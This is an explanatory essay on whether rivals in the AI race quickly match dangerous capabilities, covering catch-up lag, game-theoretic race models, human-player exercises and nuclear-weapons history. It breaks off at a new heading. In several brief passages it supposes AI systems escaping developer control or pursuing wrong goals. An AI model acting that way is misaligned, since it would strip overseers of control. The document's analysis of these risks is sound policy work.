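# The AI race and the nuclear arms race: will competitors reach the same dangerous capabilities?

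## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The AI race is the competition among companies, and the governments behind them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Most of the leading companies are American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their nearest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. People in politics and the industry often compare this competition to the nuclear arms race, in which the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States.

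The comparison usually comes with the argument that if one company reaches a dangerous capability, others soon will too, so a company that holds back falls behind without protecting anyone. Katja Grace, in *Time* (2023), described the fear that if the careful researchers do not sprint forward, "someone less responsible will". In September 2026 the national-security specialist Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, found a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it.

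The argument regained prominence in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. The company gave selected defenders access instead, and its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

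### Developers, models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest general ability available at the time. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. Training takes computing power, or compute, and lawmakers have used the amount of compute to define frontier developers. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

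The everyday definition and the legal one can cover different models. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, and better methods could let a smaller company match an older frontier model with far fewer operations. The California legislature included a finding in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks as well.

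A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The California law gives one threshold for such harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. It excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

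That defines a risk, though, and a capability is narrower. Two models have the same capability if they are equally able to write code for an attack on a power grid, even if one of them refuses nearly every such request. The risk also depends on the safeguards, on who can use the model, and on how well the grid's operators have defended it.

Much therefore depends on how a developer distributes its model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its users gain privacy, lower costs and independence from the supplier. They can also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

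### Arms race or ordinary competition

An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up its weapons or abilities mainly in response to what the other has or what it expects the other to have. A government is in an arms race if it funds an AI model because it fears what another government's model could do to its networks. A company that trains a better model mainly because customers will pay for it is in ordinary competition, even if a rival's product also spurs it on.

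Scholars of war often apply a stricter test. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more nations raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race the rate passes 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Spending on military AI was too small to produce growth like that. Bloomberg Government estimated that US defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the defence budget, so even if all of it had been new that year, it would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth. That estimate is six years old, but the article also objects that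 most money for AI is private and most of that does not go into weapons, a point that depends less on the date.

A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington states more bluntly that "AI is not an arm" and that the arms race metaphor doesn't specify how to measure who is ahead. Alina Polyakova, writing for CEPA in 2026, thought who was ahead depended on the measure, with the United States leading on capability and capital and China on cost and industrial capacity.

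The 2021 article's preferred term for relations between states is *security dilemma*, a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so both build up. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which one state fields or demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and each side's view of the other hardens.

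None of this settles whether rivals will catch up, and a competition that doesn't qualify as an arms race may still spread dangerous capabilities quickly. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Mythos Preview had no special training in hacking, and its dangers came from the same general improvements that every other leading company is pursuing. If that is right, companies will develop the same hacking skill just by trying to build a better product to sell.

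### Lag and score gap

Catch-up means that a second developer reaches a level of ability that another reached first. People measure it in two ways and often mix them up. The lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same date.

Suppose the leader first scores 150 (level L) on a test of general ability on 1 March (date T), and the follower first scores 150 on 1 December (date D). The lag is D minus T, or nine months. By 1 December the leader has reached 162, so the score gap on that date is 12 points.

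If the leader then speeds up and gains 24 points over the next nine months, while the follower still reaches every level nine months late, the score gap doubles from 12 points to 24 but the lag stays the same. Reports that the follower is falling behind and that it is keeping pace could therefore both be true.

Measuring a lag has two further problems. The exact lag can't be known until the follower reaches the leader's score. Before then, we know only that it is at least as long as the time since the leader got there. Also, a total score doesn't show which abilities produced it. The follower might score 150 mainly through mathematics and translation, and the leader mainly through finding flaws in software. The follower would then have caught up on the general test but may still be far behind on the ability that worried people in the first place.

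### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals will reach the capability that the leader has reached.
2. They will do so soon.
3. What they reach will be the same dangerous capability, and not only a similar general score.
4. Therefore one developer's restraint achieves little.

"Rivals" can mean other AI companies in general, people using open-weight models, or Chinese companies in particular. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months referred to many other AI companies and wasn't limited to one country. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April 2026 that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in "something like six months", after which any ransomware gang could use them. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the leading American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and called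 such estimates uncertain. If one American company matches another within a few months, that is little evidence of when a Chinese company will, and even less of when a criminal could run such a model at home.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. It also requires the premise that holding back is worthwhile only if it prevents others from ever getting the capability, or at least delays them for much longer than the lag.

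People who make the argument rarely state that premise, and it is easy to doubt. In the invented example, a leader that declines to build anything at level L delays that level's arrival from 1 March to 1 December. The delay might not be exactly nine months, since the follower might slow down with nobody to copy or speed up because first place is open. A lone developer's restraint therefore delays the capability by roughly the lag between leader and follower. Whether nine months is "little" depends on what people can get done in that time.

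Project Glasswing gives an early indication of how useful a head start can be. By early June 2026, about eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with the model, which is a lot for a short head start. But the company also wrote that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws. How useful the head start was therefore depends on how many of them are repaired before the next company's model arrives.

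Keeping a finished model from the public delays misuse by outsiders, but it does nothing about the risk that the developer loses control of the model on its own computers. That risk begins as soon as the model exists, so only slower development helps against it.

A short lag weakens the case for racing as well as the case for restraint. If rivals match every advance within months, a lead lasts only months, and anyone who wants to race for it needs a reason to think that is long enough to matter. The usual reason is that being first might bring a permanent advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some writers expect the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be able to take over the world. On that view the length of the lag hardly matters, because the follower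 would never get to use what it builds.

### Three policies from the same premises

Many who accept that rivals are close behind conclude that the leader must develop AI faster. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view, from the same year, that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and to spare American developers European-style rules.

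Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest statement of this policy from a frontier developer. The paper describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens export controls on advanced chips and stops Chinese companies from using distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which gives "critical breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms". In the second, the United States does not act, and Chinese models are a few months behind American ones or level with them.

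The paper accepts that rivals are close and proposes to widen the lag. It also differs from Cruz on safety, since Anthropic fears that a close race would press companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic even has doubts about the word "race", because it suggests a finish line and the company expects the contest to continue. The paper's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that a year or two of advantage would be put to good use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its competitors, and not everyone is convinced by its case. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's policy writing to religious dogma, closed to contrary evidence. Rendall and colleagues reject the whole approach. They argue that the United States could lose such a race, that racing could help to start a war, and that the winner might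 lose control of what it had built. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to do so.

Another policy assumes that rivals will reach the same capabilities and focuses on preparing before they do. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer", "a limited time window" in which defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, she argues, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster can often be reproduced on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Export controls can therefore limit who competes at the frontier, but they cannot keep a particular hacking skill scarce for long. Toner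 would use the buffer to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broader vaccines and plan for recovery after large attacks. She also favours modest delays before a capability becomes widely available, to give defenders more time. She accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she is even less hopeful that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

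The remaining policy is for developers to agree on limits. The argument's conclusion is only about one developer's restraint, not what several could achieve together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We must slow the pace". He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would seek terms with authoritarian states, to the extent that compliance can be verified. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He argued that models can now teach them this, and that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,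 Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic gave defenders access to its model in April and published its case for a longer American lead in May, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated slowing in September. These policies can be combined, and Amodei's plan keeps the export controls. But they conflict in places, especially when a government must persuade a rival to accept limits while trying to keep it a year or two behind.

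In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would do better if both held back, but neither dares to go first without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

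## Models of technology races and games played to test them

Martin compares the position of the AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, but several other games might also fit a race. In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Changing a single payoff can make holding back sensible when it would otherwise be foolish.

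### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose developers A and B can each race or hold back. In the tables below A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better. The numbers are only an illustration. In a prisoner's dilemma they might look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model of a race, two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise. The two need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating that both believe will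 be enforced.

The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can desert to catch a hare. To turn the first table into a stag hunt, it is enough to cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing, and if both race, neither wants to stop alone. So the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. An agreement with inspections could work here, because inspections give each side reason to trust the other and neither gains by cheating.

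One reason racing alone might be worth less than 4 is the chance of an accident. Suppose a lone racer gets 4 if it avoids disaster and 0 if it causes one. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3.6 on average, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 25 percent, racing alone is worth less than 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore be playing different games. If A puts the risk at 50 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, B will race whatever A does. A would prefer that both hold back, but once it expects B to race, it races too.

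RAND, an American policy research organisation, has described the US-Chinese contest as a possible prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a set of such games to include dangers that build up over time, including misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) also considers deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint and so have nothing to negotiate about.

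### Jervis's security dilemma

Governments usually have to guess which game they are in. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that two states that only want to be safe can still frighten each other into building up arms. Whether they do depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, because a state then can't protect itself without appearing to prepare an attack, and waiting is dangerous. When defence is easier and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming anyone.

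AI does badly on the second test. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people repairing the software and to people breaking into it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting either means looking into a rival's economic and military secrets. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles. Each side might overrate its own strength and enter a war that both expected to win.

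Contributors to the 2025 collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and that a quick and open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners and the consequences get worse as the models improve. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, which may be unrealistic, because Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make both sides more secretive.

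### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replace the choice between racing and holding back with a sliding scale of caution. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance draws from anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
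- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s*, its skill minus its precautions, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, set by the winner's own precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point, so skill usually decides the race when *μ* is large, and recklessness usually decides it when *μ* is small.

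If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 don't know their own or each other's capability, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose a safety level of 0.5, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.5 to it, because the AI will be safe half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it already had a one-in-two chance of winning, and in that case the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

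The general formula for teams that know nothing is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*.

Suppose instead that both teams know everything, the leader's capability is 0.3 above its rival's, and *e* is still 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival would drop to just below 0.2 to overtake it, since a small chance of a safe win is better than a certain loss. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to give up all safety to catch it. The leader therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the capabilities of two random teams differ by 1/3 on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent.

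The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, and so does a larger *μ*. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. It falls because only a team that knows it is weak takes risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

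In this model, ignorance of rivals' capabilities is, oddly, always safest, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In a later formal model, a small lead only improves the odds, and publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private unless small leads are very decisive. States that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to race, while those that learn they are close drop their precautions.

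The case with full information is the most relevant to catch-up, since AI companies publish test scores and can try one another's products. When enmity is at its maximum, the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as what a rival could gain by taking none. For example, if full precautions take three months and the nearest rival is nine months behind, the leader can take them all and stay ahead. If the rival is one month behind, the leader can't. A short lag is therefore dangerous in this model whether or not the follower would misuse what it builds.

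But teams in the model cannot decline to race, or wait and learn more first. Even a team that chooses complete safety builds the AI if it wins.

### Safety Not Guaranteed

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states gain knowledge of a technology at an uncertain pace, so the one behind may catch up. At every step, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, if its rival hasn't ended the race first.

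In this model, catching up can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, it has a real chance of winning, so both states deploy and the shared risk rises. But a very hostile laggard whose inferior technology might still work will deploy it immediately, before understanding it. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, and the risk falls. The most reckless player in this model can therefore be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' fully informed teams are most reckless when they are level.

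Safety research can also increase the danger in the model. In one worked case with fairly low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it before mastering the technology. While the risk of the most powerful version is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys it. They may deploy the weaker version, but only if they are level. Below about 17 percent, they deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A technical advance that cuts its risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes the world more dangerous, because the states now take a 16 percent risk where before they took 5 percent or none. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the states are deploying the powerful version, which happens sooner when enmity is high, further improvements reduce the total risk.

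Safety research backfires in the model only near the point at which a government changes its mind, so the result does not show that safety research is harmful in general. The model also assumes that states know the risk exactly, which real governments don't. A government that already thinks the technology is safe has no restraint for the research to weaken.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

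In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the usual assumption that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this advantage makes racing irrational. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, its rivals have strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be hard for its makers to control. If they did control it, whoever was in charge could escape the checks of a liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would prefer restraint if it were confident that the others would hold back too.

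In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring complete dominance, partly because espionage could erase the winner's lead. They think cooperation could deliver most of the benefits at much less risk. In their October 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, they explain in more detail how a race weakens control. AGI is quicker to build without safety work, so a race takes time away from safety research. It also makes it harder for the United States and China to do that research together.

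Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays Rendall and colleagues discuss, drew the opposite lesson from the same danger. He argued that if America is well ahead, it can use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If it holds back, it may leave those decisions to a rival, and he feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. This is the best reply to the claim that racing is self-defeating, because whoever builds the system decides how careful to be. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

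The reply works in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution. But the leader has to gain that lead first, and if its rival speeds up in response, both develop the technology sooner and the gap between them is no wider. Rendall and colleagues have other doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not start a preventive war while it was losing, and that China would then accept American terms or America could disarm it with tolerable losses. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, but they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

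Whether to hold back when the rival won't depends heavily on enmity. Suppose one's own safe success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and *e* is 0.5, so that a rival's safe success is worth 0.5. If the rival working alone would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, holding back is worth 0.45. If both race with equal chances of winning, racing is worth 0.75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so it is the worse choice if it raises the risk of disaster above 40 percent. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and racing is better at any risk short of certain disaster. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and the critics of racing is about how bad it would be for the other side to win.

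Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a government give away safety methods, which it can do without waiting for its rival. No country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, in Stafford and colleagues' model, a partial improvement in safety could tempt a hesitant rival to deploy its AI.

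### Experiments and exercises with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people actually play a race game, whereas theorists assume that players work out the best strategy. The 338 people whose choices it analyses, out of 471 recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front when the game ended won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent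 depending on the group.

The main predictions, which the two researchers had registered in advance, failed. Participants took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. They did play Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, in a group the researchers added later.

The payoffs may explain part of this. In a nine-round game against somebody who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so an occasional Unsafe choice was worth the risk in every group.

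The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disasters in the formal models hurt everyone.

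Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, simulates a much richer world. Players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and make decisions as AI advances. Facilitators reviewed the 43 games they had run over four years and found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

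These patterns come from facilitators' experience of the games, which were not controlled experiments. Nobody ran the same game with and without a close rival, so the 43 games can't show how much having one changed the players' behaviour. The designers also chose a world in which AI becomes transformative and companies and states compete over it, which partly explains why the players raced.

RAND's exercises last about two hours and usually begin with a crisis. Rich Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a run. According to RAND's page for its *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs is now in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a race. The players advise the US president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to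 spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

The players all had the same briefing, but their advice followed their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Similarly, in the two tables above, which game the players think they are in depends on their estimate of the danger. The players also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim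 to have reached AGI was true and whether that AGI would bring a lasting lead.

Six runs can show that a line of reasoning occurs to people, but not how often real officials would follow it. The players in Two Moonshots were on the American side, in a scenario where China had already begun a crash programme, so the exercise can't test whether China would start one or how it would respond to an American offer. The game also lasted only two hours, and players didn't face the consequences of recommending a risky course. A president would face them, but would also have more time, more staff and better intelligence.

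### Which assumptions can data check?

*Information in risky technology races* warns readers not to rely too much on any one model, including its own, and asks them to test the assumptions against real races. Some of the assumptions are fairly easy to test. Researchers can estimate the leader's margin and the number of close rivals from benchmark scores. They can also compare companies' release dates and safety rules to see whether one company's shortcut leads others to copy it, as players in the experiment seemed to do. They would still have to rule out a common cause, such as a new training method that reached every company at once.

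The time lost to precautions may be the most useful thing to measure, because it determines whether a given lag is long or short, but outsiders can rarely measure it. A company's records would show how many weeks its testing took and whether managers shortened it when a competitor was about to release a model. They would also help to show whether *μ* is large or small, that is, whether companies get ahead mainly through better research or by skipping checks.

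Armstrong and colleagues assume a single finish line, after which the losers no longer matter. This has not happened so far, since companies have kept competing after each rival's release. But that is weak evidence about superintelligence, because those who expect a decisive advantage expect it from systems that nobody has built yet. The probability of disaster is even harder to estimate. Tests and past incidents can show how current AI systems fail, but the race models are about future systems, which have no record of failures. Leaders' statements and the concessions they will make for an agreement give some evidence of enmity, though a government that hopes to frighten its rival into a deal has a reason to exaggerate it.

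## How fast rivals matched nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one 49 months later. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares America's present lead in AI to that four-year lead. But other countries took much longer than the Soviet Union, and most never built a bomb.

### First tests and lags

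A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. In a two-stage thermonuclear bomb, the usual kind of hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of light atoms until their nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy.

Most of the dates below come from OSTI's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a history by the US Department of Energy. The two American dates come from the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Each lag is the number of months after the American test, rounded to the nearest month.

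| Country | First fission test | Lag | First two-stage test | Lag | Months between its own two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | – | 1 November 1952 | – | 88 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 49 | 22 November 1955 | 37 | 75 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 87 | 8 November 1957 | 60 | 61 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 175 | 24 August 1968 | 190 | 102 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 231 | 17 June 1967 | 176 | 32 |

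Every follower except France had a shorter lag on the hydrogen bomb than on the fission bomb. China tested its fission bomb 56 months after France but its hydrogen bomb 14 months before France. Zhang (2024) reports in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that a leader of the Chinese weapons programme guessed in January 1967 that France would test that year, and the scientists moved their own date from October to July. "Being ahead of France" became their slogan. Many Chinese experts date the country's first hydrogen bomb to a smaller two-stage test on 28 December 1966, which would make China's lag behind the United States 170 months.

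### The Soviet test of 1953

The table leaves out a bomb that the Soviet Union exploded on 12 August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. Its designers called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Chemical explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a uranium core. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that chemical explosives are too weak to compress such a large mass well, so the design could not be scaled up almost without limit, as a two-stage bomb can. About 80 percent of the Sloika's energy came from fission, so American experts usually class it as a "boosted" fission bomb and date the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955.

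That distinction is technically reasonable, but it makes the American lead look more secure than it was. The American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid, so it was useless as a weapon. An aircraft could carry the Sloika, which exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The American device also got about 80 percent of its energy from fission. If the capability that matters is destroying a city with a bomb that uses fusion, the Soviet Union was arguably ahead in August 1953. The Soviet lag was either nine or 37 months, depending on what counts as the same weapon, and American officials had political reasons to prefer the stricter definition.

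### A race in which the leader changed

The Soviet Union was first to fly an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent. Its R-7 flew the full distance in August 1957, and the American Atlas did so 15 months later, in November 1958. The R-7 also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. Sputnik shocked the American public, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reports that the government already knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite by the end of the year.

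*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives a different order, with the United States getting the missile in 1959 and the Soviet Union in 1960. Those years fit when the missiles entered service, so the Soviet Union tested its missile more than a year before the United States but deployed it slightly later.

### What set the pace

Each follower spent part of its lag hardly trying to build a bomb. China officially began its nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, 114 months after the first American test, and tested a bomb 117 months later. Almost half of its lag therefore had nothing to do with how hard the bomb was to build.

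The United States, the leader in the race, had also wasted time. In the first three years of serious government interest, its programme was a badly run committee that spent $15 million. British scientists had worked out that a bomb was practical and sent their report to Washington, but the committee's head filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. After that, the government fully supported the project and, by Ord's figures, spent about $1.8 billion on it in the next three years. The first test came 34 months after General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942.

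Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project by 1945 but still felt no urgency, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which describes research by the historian David Holloway. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943 and expanded greatly only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The first Soviet test came 48 months later. The Soviet Union took 14 months longer than the United States to go from full commitment to a first test, even though it knew a bomb was possible and had detailed stolen plans. During that time, it was also rebuilding from a ruinous war and was short of uranium.

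#### Knowing that it worked

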